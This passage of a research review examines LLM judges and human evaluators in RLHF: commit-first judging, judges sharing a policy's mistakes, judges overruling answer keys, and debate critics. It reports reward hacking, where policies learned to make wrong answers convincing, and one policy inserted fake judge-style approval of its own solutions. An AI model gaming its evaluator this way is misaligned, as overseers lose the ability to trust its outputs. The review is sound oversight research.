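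The last point is fair, since Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for getting wrong solutions past a judge, while Wen and colleagues only rewarded apparent quality. The comparison with hurried evaluators is less convincing. Someone with three minutes can still look up a quotation, as the evaluators in the study could, but a reward model without the passage can't check anything. Evaluators' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy.

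The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the missing information. That isn't quite right, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand. The main text calls the training a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't discuss either limitation.

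#### What survives the critique

Nobody has disputed that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, but the human results support a narrower claim about the cause than the paper's title suggests. On QuALITY, the judge used in training couldn't check the answers, and the policy usually couldn't work them out. Under those conditions, the policy learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and the effect carried over from the reward model to people who had the passage. This is a realistic concern for tasks that are beyond both the judge and the policy. It isn't evidence that RLHF has this effect when the judge can check the work, and the corrected run suggests that the policy may then learn to answer correctly instead.

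The programming result holds up better, but it is limited too. The reward was two easy tests, chosen to resemble the tests that people write. Training on it produced programs that passed people's easy tests but were no more correct overall. The result shows a danger for anyone who reviews code with a few quick tests, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who work through the logic or have a thorough set of tests.

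Chandna and colleagues accept the broader concern that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The researchers measured misleading language rather than whether people could detect errors.

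But training on what people find persuasive doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how texts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the political attitudes of 835 people. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier version. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. This further training used a fixed set of arguments, so the model could not generate new ones and learn from which of them worked, as it could in reinforcement learning.

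### How well people detect errors in other studies

Later studies show when people catch or miss a model's mistakes, but they don't repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison of the same policy before and after training.

#### Learning that a model is unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The study used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants relied on the model after the first four.

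When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a consistently right model 67% of the time and with a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth helped a model only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

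The researchers chose questions that people find difficult. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. The results may therefore overstate how easily a model can mislead people about things they understand. But they suggest that evaluators won't discover on their own that a policy has become less trustworthy, and evaluators in real training often have no answer key to check against.

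#### Experts and mathematical proofs

Experts with more time do considerably better. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems available in May 2026. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 proofs. The editors passed 17 proofs with at most minor revisions, required major revisions for 3 and rejected 19.

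The referees often found that a proof covered the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest step. Some proofs described that step as standard, or cited papers that didn't contain the result they needed. One proof credited an earlier paper with a theorem practically the same as the one it had to prove, and all three referees noticed. Another used a result that holds "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows for exceptions, as if it held everywhere. All three referees recommended rejection, but the report says the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

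These proofs contain the kind of subtle error that people worry about, a flaw at the decisive point of work that otherwise looks professional. But the developers hadn't trained these systems to win the referees' approval, so the study doesn't show that such training caused the pattern. A false positive rate can't be calculated from the study either, because a proof counted as correct if all the referees missed its error, and there was no better authority to check them against.

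Some wrong proofs were easy to reject because the model that wrote them admitted they were incomplete, but models don't do this reliably. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, found that even OpenAI's o3 was more likely to give an incorrect proof than to acknowledge uncertainty.

Errors also reach published work. Shurui Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A sign error is easy to see once someone points it out, but it can be hard to find in a long paper.

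#### When the model also gives advice

Expertise protects people less when they see a model's verdict before forming their own. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI system gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, and crowd workers did so 75.5% of the time. People who saw no label made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

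The form of the advice also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. This made people much more accurate when the model was right but gave them no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Showing them the evidence the assistant had found, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the assistant judged correctly. On claims it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without the evidence.

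In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded accepted some of an AI assistant's incorrect recommendations but caught most of them. They checked each legal requirement separately, which may have made the mistakes easier to find than they would be in a long argument for a single conclusion.

### What results from people say about LLM judges

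The main handicap of Wen and colleagues' evaluators was their three-minute limit. An LLM judge can process a whole 5,000-token passage every time, so the evaluators' FPR is a poor estimate of a capable judge's FPR on the same text. LLM judges may also check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. One scientist commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which an AI reviewer had found a potentially serious problem.

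LLM judges also fail in ways that people probably wouldn't. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models as code reviewers. At its high effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An LLM judge can therefore accept an error it has already found, perhaps because it judges that the task didn't require the missing behaviour.

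Errors that fool automatic judges can also fool people. This happened on QuALITY, where the reward models had learned from human preferences and may have shared some human weaknesses. But the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest that it doesn't always happen, so an error has to be tested separately on people and on each judge.

Wen and colleagues also can't show whether stronger judges let through subtler errors, because they did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same reward model. Chandna and colleagues came closer when they gave the reward model the full passage, but measured only the policy's accuracy. None of the studies of human evaluators described here has compared how long people take to find the errors a weak judge accepts with how long they take to find those a strong judge accepts.

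## Whether the judge can solve the task itself

An LLM judge can accept a fluent wrong answer for two reasons, even without a time limit like the one Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced. It may be able to solve the task but be swayed by the answer it is grading, which is called anchoring. Or it may make the same mistake as the policy, so the wrong answer looks right however carefully it checks.

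Anchoring should disappear if the judge has to work out its own answer before using the candidate answer it has been asked to grade, but a shared mistake will remain because the judge's own answer will contain it too.

### Making the judge answer first

After self-play, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted most of its own wrong answers to school maths problems. The model can solve about 93% of these problems when it works them out, so it had the ability to reject nearly all of those answers. Zhou tried several ways to make the judge use that ability.

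| What the judge does | FPR after training | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer it is shown | 0.906 | 1,319 |
| Is told to solve the problem itself before scoring | 0.719 | 128 |
| Must write its own answer first, with the candidate in view | 0.012 | 128 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate | 0.010 | 1,319 |

The third row shows commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before making any comparison, and the system accepts the candidate only if it matches. In the smaller sample, the policy got roughly 90 questions wrong. The judge accepted about 64 of those wrong answers when told to recompute, and about one when it had to commit first. The method also worked for Llama-3.1 8B, whose discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

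Zhou concludes that anchoring, rather than a lack of ability, caused the false positives. This is probably partly right, but the two judges may also have differed in how much working they could do. The standard prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently, but it also required the score before the explanation, and the output was limited to 256 tokens. If the recompute prompt kept this format, the judge could not write out a solution before giving its score. The model needs that space, since it answered only about 20% of the questions correctly when it acted as the policy under similar restrictions. A fairer test of anchoring would give both judges the same space to write out a solution and change only whether they commit to an answer first.

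Commit-first judging needs an answer that a program can match, such as a number, which an essay lacks. Telling a judge to answer first still leaves it free to prefer an answer that differs from its own, which may be why this did not protect GPT-4.1 from Liu and colleagues' policy. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a looser version on summaries. Their judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness and style, citing passages from the source. It can't change these notes, and it must base its scores and ranking on them. This made the verdicts much less sensitive to labels that misstated what kind of system had written each summary. But the judge writes its notes after reading the summaries, so the method protects less against a misleading summary than against a misleading label.

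#### Using the judge's own answer as the reward

Zhou also repeated the self-play with a reward that accepted the policy's answer only if it matched the answer the judge had worked out without seeing the policy's. Over three runs, none of about 380 wrong answers passed, whereas the FPR had reached 0.89 under the original reward. Removing the false positives left the policy's accuracy about the same.

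The result was similar when Gemma-3 12B was the policy and Qwen3 4B supplied the answers that Gemma's had to match. The FPR stayed at about 0.005 in all three runs. Qwen also judged answers from two runs in which Gemma had learned to fool its own judge. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, but at most 1% when it solved the problems first. The difference in working space is explicit here, because Qwen could reason for up to 2,048 tokens when solving the problems.

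### The ceiling on false positives

Commit-first judging limits the FPR to the judge's own error rate. Call the correct answer y, the candidate c and the judge's answer s. The judge accepts only if s = c. If the candidate is wrong, c differs from y, so a judge that accepts it must have got the question wrong too. Therefore

FPR = P(s = c, given that c is wrong) ≤ P(s ≠ y, given that c is wrong) = 1 − solve accuracy.

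With a solve accuracy of 0.93, the FPR can be at most 0.07. The measured rate of about 0.01 is lower still, because a judge that gets a question wrong usually gives a different wrong answer from the policy's. This can be written as

FPR = (1 − solve accuracy) × m,

where m is the share of the judge's wrong answers that match the candidate. An FPR of 0.012 and an error rate of 0.07 make m about 0.17.

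The bound assumes that seeing the candidate doesn't change the judge's answer, because researchers normally measure solve accuracy without showing the judge a candidate. If the candidate makes the judge more likely to give the same wrong answer, the judge's accuracy during grading will be lower than 0.93 and the true ceiling will be higher than 0.07. Hiding the candidate until the judge has answered removes this problem.

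The judge's mistakes can still be correlated with the policy's even when the candidate is hidden. The bound uses the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, and these may be the questions the judge finds hardest. This hardly mattered in Zhou's experiment because the policy got about 80% of the questions wrong. Even if the judge's errors all fell among those questions, the ceiling would only rise from 0.07 to about 0.09. But if the policy got only 10% of the questions wrong, and the judge's 7% of errors all fell within that 10%, the judge would solve only 30% of the questions the policy got wrong, and the ceiling would be 0.70. An overall solve accuracy of 93% is therefore much less informative about a judge when the policy is strong.

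Zhou also uses the bound to detect anchoring. The recompute prompt's FPR of 0.719 exceeds the ceiling by 0.649. Zhou calculates from this excess that the judge's answer carries at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information about the candidate. This assumes that the judge solved each problem and compared the answers, as instructed, but a judge that skipped the solving would show the same excess.

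Commit-first judging can also reject correct answers. When the candidate is correct, the judge accepts it only if its own answer is correct too, so the TPR equals the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got right. This accuracy was 97% for Qwen3 4B on school maths, but a judge that solved only 60% of those questions would reject 40% of the correct answers. Reasoning judges have a milder form of this problem because they often solve the question for comparison without being told to. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found that 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

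### Committing to a program first

The method helped less when Zhou applied it to the best-of-16 coding experiment described earlier. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the judge's approval rate for the selected programs exceeded their pass rate on the hidden tests.

| Qwen3 judge | Scores the program directly | Commits to a sketch of a solution first | Commits to a runnable program first |
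|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It had also written the programs, so its solutions probably contained similar mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved by about 15 points (95% interval 6 to 24). Zhou says that committing first helps every larger judge, but gives a direct comparison only for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger judges clearly did better than the smallest, and the gain levelled off at 8 billion parameters.

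A gap of more than 20 points remained at 8 billion parameters, although the same judge showed no gap on single programs. So selecting the best of 16 still found programs the judge wrongly approved. The ceiling derived above doesn't strictly apply here either. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge has to decide whether a candidate agrees with its own solution, and it can get that wrong too.

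### A mistake that the judge shares

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) gives the clearest example of a strong judge endorsing a mistake it might make itself. Gozel first checked the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Commit-first judging made sense for 24 of the prompts, but none of them used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, much like Zhou's recompute prompt, and a copied typo shows that all nine come from the same original.

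Gozel then tested one of these frameworks, DeepEval, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and no reference solution. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, eight per round for twelve rounds, or 96 candidates per run. After each round, the system kept the two highest-scoring programs as starting points for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests the search could use and half from the judge. A separate set of hidden tests measured correctness but did not affect selection.

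A candidate counted as fooling the evaluator if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passed all the visible tests reached 0.8 if the judge gave it at least 0.6.

#### The interval-merging bug

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates fooled the evaluator. All the candidates passed every visible test, and the average final-round score was 0.97 in one run and 0.96 in the other.

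The winning program merged two intervals whenever

current_start <= last_end + 1.

For the intervals (1,2) and (3,4), this condition becomes 3 <= 2 + 1, which is true, so the program returns (1,4). But these intervals don't touch, and the merged one wrongly includes everything between 2 and 3. The correct condition leaves out the "+ 1" and merges only intervals that overlap or share an endpoint, such as (1,2) and (2,3). The visible test for touching intervals used that pair, which both versions of the program merge correctly.

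The judge gave the faulty program full marks and wrote that it "correctly handles touching intervals", citing the faulty line and giving (1,2) and (3,4) as an example. So it identified the relevant line and what it did, but treated this as what the task required. The judge's mistake may come from ranges of whole numbers, where the extra 1 would make sense because no whole number lies between 2 and 3.

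A judge can also recognise a mistake but be too generous about it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares LLM judges with expert markers on students' maths solutions, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. Stricter marking instructions might help in such cases, but they would not help a judge that considers the faulty line correct. When Gozel limited the judge to all-or-nothing scores, the search still ended with faulty programs and a perfect evaluation score.

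The bug is not especially subtle either. Anyone who ran the program on (1,2) and (3,4) would see it at once, although a reader who only checked the code against the visible tests could easily miss it. Gozel did not test whether people notice the bug.

#### The smaller judge and the solving test

With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96 candidates fooled it, and the final programs were correct. Many of the other 92 may have been correct programs rather than errors that Haiku rejected. The search keeps whatever scores well, so if the judge favours correct programs early on, most later candidates will be correct too.

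To find out why the judges differed, Gozel asked each judge to solve the tasks three times and ran their programs on the hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, and its answers contained variants of the same misconception. Haiku solved it all three times. Haiku, the cheaper judge, therefore seems to have resisted the bug because it was better at solving this particular task.

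The samples are too small to establish that. If the two models were equally good at the task, four successes in six attempts would still split this unevenly between them 40% of the time. Most of the 96 candidates in a run descend from the same few programs, so they aren't independent observations, and the comparison is effectively between two runs with Opus and one with Haiku. The judge's explanation is better evidence of a misconception than these counts, because in it the judge defends the faulty behaviour with a specific example.

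#### Where committing first backfired

Gozel then had Opus solve each task once before the search began and compare every candidate with its own solution. The results went in opposite directions on the interval task and a second task, parsing written durations.

| Task and judge | Candidates that fooled the evaluator, out of 96 | Score on the hidden tests at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, standard judge | 90 and 93 | 0.667 in both runs |
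| Intervals, commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Durations, standard judge | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Durations, commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 in one run, 0.667 in the other |

On the duration task, Opus committed to a program that accepted malformed durations, which a parser should reject. In one run, the candidates ended with a score of 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own program, but the evaluator gave them 0.99. The standard judge had done better, even though neither Opus nor Haiku solved this task in any of their three attempts. It could still give correct programs high marks because it had no wrong program of its own to compare them with, as the commit-first judge did.

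Gozel argues that commit-first judging makes the judge anchor on its own answer instead of the candidate's, and that a quick solving test can predict whether the method is safe. The first claim follows from how the method works, and the duration task illustrates it. The second needs more evidence. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, which should have predicted that committing first was unsafe, yet it worked perfectly there. In both runs where Gozel recorded the committed solution, it was correct. If Opus's true success rate were one in three, that would happen only one time in nine. Either Opus is better at the task than the three attempts suggest, or those two runs were lucky.

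The other two tasks showed no effect, because Sonnet solved them from the start. Gozel reports that the rule for choosing tasks, which Gozel fixed before the experiment, would have excluded all four. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the candidate programs' records and the tests, so others can check the counts. The experiment shows that a strong judge can share a mistake with the model it grades and that selection can then spread the mistake, but it can't show how often this happens.

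### Judges that overrule the answer key

A correct reference answer should protect a judge from its own misconceptions. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges struggle with questions they can't answer themselves and that a correct reference written by a person helps. But the judge has to use the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that conflicts with what they know.

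They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answer with a wrong one. They instructed 13 judges to grade candidate answers against the given reference. Each judge saw one candidate that matched the new reference, which it should have accepted, and one that gave the original answer, which it should have rejected. In a random swap, the new reference was an unrelated answer of the same type, such as another person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable alternative.

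The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did worst.

| Judge | Random swap: original → swapped reference | Plausible swap: original → swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
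| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

In most of the new mistakes, a judge rejected a candidate that matched the reference. But a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so Llama's score of 36.2% means it also accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

The judges' knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly fell. The judges also overruled the reference more often when the replacement was a famous person, and less often when the question concerned facts that change quickly. Zhao and colleagues suggested a similar reason why large judges accept near-empty answers.

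If a reference answer is wrong, a developer may want the judge to overrule it. But a judge that can do this can also overrule a correct reference when it is mistaken. The swapped answers include similar cases, such as facts that have changed since the model's training.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem. Greater size alone didn't remove it, since Qwen2.5 32B lost more accuracy than the 7B version on one dataset. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any of the eight tests, and reasoning greatly reduced the losses of Qwen3 30B. The problem had nearly disappeared in the most capable judges in the study, though the results don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of better training.

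Asking an older model to reason was less reliable. With chain-of-thought instructions, GPT-4o's loss under random swaps on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while its loss under plausible swaps shrank from 22.0 to 17.8. Reasoning apparently gave the model more opportunity to return to its own answer when the reference was absurd.

### What a more capable judge gains

Models that are better at a task are usually better at judging it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models and found that solving and judging accuracy correlated at 0.80 in maths, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. But *Variation in Verification* (Zhou and colleagues) found that judging improved steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty and hardly at all on the hardest ones. GPT-4o therefore had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter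 judge on the problems where a better judge would be most useful.

Chen and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model compared its own answer with another model's and only the other answer was correct. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in 86% of these cases in maths, and stronger models generally did so more often than weaker ones. Models made this mistake less often when they wrote a longer chain of thought before the verdict.

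Most of this apparent favouritism may reflect questions that the judge can't solve. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too, and the researchers attribute 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to the judges' general difficulty with the questions. The remaining self-preference could still grow with model size, even as the judge was fooled less often overall. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the chance that a Qwen2.5 judge preferred its own inferior answer fell from 49.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 22.3% at 32 billion, while the part specific to its own answers rose from about zero to 11.9 percentage points.

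In the formula for commit-first judging, greater ability lowers the first factor, the judge's error rate, but may raise the second, m, which depends on how often the judge and the policy make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* estimates how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers also used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models, which is commit-first judging in which the judge never sees the candidate. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

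Newer judges from different developers also share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of them, but the judges made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two such judges would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with about 0.6% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were only 66% accurate. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair made almost no difference. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels, which would make accurate judges appear to be wrong together.

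Even so, a more capable judge can be fooled less often. In an invented example, suppose its solve accuracy on tasks the policy gets wrong rises from 0.80 to 0.95, while m, the share of its mistakes that match the policy's, doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The FPR then falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Selection or training can push m towards 1, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the judge would also give. The FPR would then rise to its ceiling of 0.05, still well below the weaker judge's ceiling of 0.20.

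That protection depends on the judge being good at the particular questions the policy gets wrong, and on it using that ability, which Zhou's anchored judge didn't do. The errors that survive are ones the judge and the policy share, and they aren't necessarily subtle to people. A person who doesn't share the misconception may need only one well-chosen test to expose them.

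## Adding a critic to help the judge

A judge that misses an error on its own may still recognise it when another model points it out, because checking one objection is usually easier than searching a whole answer. In a set-up researchers call debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic comments on it, and a judge, usually a weaker model, reads both before giving its verdict. Researchers hope the critic will find errors too subtle for the judge to find alone, but the critic could also fool the judge, for instance into rejecting correct answers.

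### What a weaker judge does with criticism

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on fixed answers, without any training. A strong model wrote solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The same model then acted as the critic and could agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model from the same developer judged each solution, first alone and then with the critique. The gold labels came from hidden tests for the programming problems and answer grids for the puzzles.

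The table shows how many percentage points the judge's acceptance rates changed when it also saw the critique. The last column shows the share of its correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own, first without the critique and then with it.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Correct answers accepted (TPR) | Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
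| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +0.9 | +4.5 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | 61% → 25% |

The critique raised the discrimination of the first three judges by 25 to 37 points and made little difference to the other two. But a helpful critic doesn't always make a judge harder to fool. Claude Opus 4.5 improved because it accepted many more correct answers, even though it also accepted slightly more wrong ones.

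Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism rather than accept and summarise it. Neither condition held for the last two judges, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The figures for checking are also rough, because they come from a single language model's review of the transcripts.

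In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The total can't be lower than 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n, an error a reader could easily miss. Without a critic, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a new case with three nodes and rejected the program.

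In the other example, the critic told the judge, gpt-oss-20b, that a program failed when the input was 0. Running the program on 0 prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The judge replied that the code handled 0 separately, which it doesn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

#### The critic's ability sets the limit

The three judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as their critics, so a stronger judge has less to gain from the same critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion one, the larger judge did much better than the smaller one alone, but no better when both had the critic. The critic's contribution fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to verdicts of "correct" and "wrong". A simpler prompt also cut the smaller judge's gain to 7.3 points, so part of the original gain arose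 because the first prompt had lowered the judge's score when it worked alone.

By the published counts, the critics accepted between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers. In most of the cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the solver's view of the problem and checked the answer only against that. The Gemini and Claude judges accepted wrong puzzle answers for the same reason, whereas the two weakest judges accepted wrong programs mostly because they repeated claims without checking them. We would expect this if stronger judges are left with subtler errors, since questioning a premise is harder than running a check. But this compares errors on puzzles with errors on programs, which may explain much of the difference.

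A later analysis by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, casts doubt on how independently the judge was checking. The 35-billion-parameter judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without scrutiny. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop, but a judge can also check superficially and then agree with the critic.

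The same post adds maths problems and reports that debate helped in five of eight pairings, compared with a judge that read the solution and the solver's defence of it. This baseline makes one of the five gains look better than it is. On maths, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 when it also read the defence, and 0.746 in a full debate, so the critic only offset the drop caused by the defence. A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers, but the five gains remained when Elasky and colleagues measured discrimination instead.

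### Training the policy and the critic together

Critics may behave differently once training rewards them for winning. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

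In the debate runs, the same model learned to write both solutions and critiques. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The policy's reward was the share of votes to accept the solution, and the critic's reward was the share to reject it. If the judge voted to accept six times, the policy received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Each vote to reject therefore raised the critic's reward, even when the solution was correct.

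Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. After the peak, accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic but fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising. This difference matters more in practice than the difference in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

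The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. It is related to discrimination by

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s))),

where p is the share of answers that are correct and s is the share that the judge accepts. Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. Since accuracy was falling from about 73% and approval was rising, the square root was probably growing, so the judge's discrimination must have fallen even faster. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

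Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slow learning is probably not the whole explanation, though, because when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the policy and critic against each other, neither improved consistently after about 40% of the training steps.

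Other kinds of help did not work. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, adding a critic that was not trained alongside the policy did not improve on the judge alone, so the benefit seems to depend on the critic adapting as the policy changes.

### The errors in the transcripts

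Without a critic, the policy learned to add comments approving its own solution, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers included such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one published transcript, the judge accepted a wrong answer. In the problem, a boss places letters 1 to 9 in order on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. In the policy's solution, each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and letter 9 always comes next.

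But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places or be absent, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

The judge called the reasoning sound and missed that its own summary contradicted the solution by putting letter 9 last instead of first. The answer's error is fairly subtle, because the counting is right but an assumption about the situation is wrong. However, the answer also contains several paragraphs of imagined approval and breaks off in fragments about being rewarded. A person would distrust it at once, even if they couldn't say where the maths went wrong. We can't tell from the transcript whether the judge missed the error because it was subtle or because the imagined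 approval swayed it.

A second transcript shows a critic catching a subtle error in under 100 words. The policy had to minimise a product that depended on a quantity E. It correctly showed that E is at least about 3.62, but then assumed that E could equal that value. The critic pointed out that a cubic equation that needs three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge confirmed this with its own calculation and rejected the answer. In a third transcript, the critic raised a false objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

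Only one of the five published transcripts shows an accepted wrong answer, so they are weak evidence about the overall mix of errors. Late in training with a critic, the policy no longer impersonated the judge, but it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic therefore seems to have suppressed the crudest tricks. Kenton and colleagues did not count the accepted errors by type or test whether people could find them.

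They did try to produce subtle errors, by telling the policy to hide one mistake in an otherwise rigorous solution. Early on, the policy's mistakes were often blatant. In one case, it showed that its method found no solution and then announced the answer 1024 anyway. With further training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

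### When the critic fools the judge

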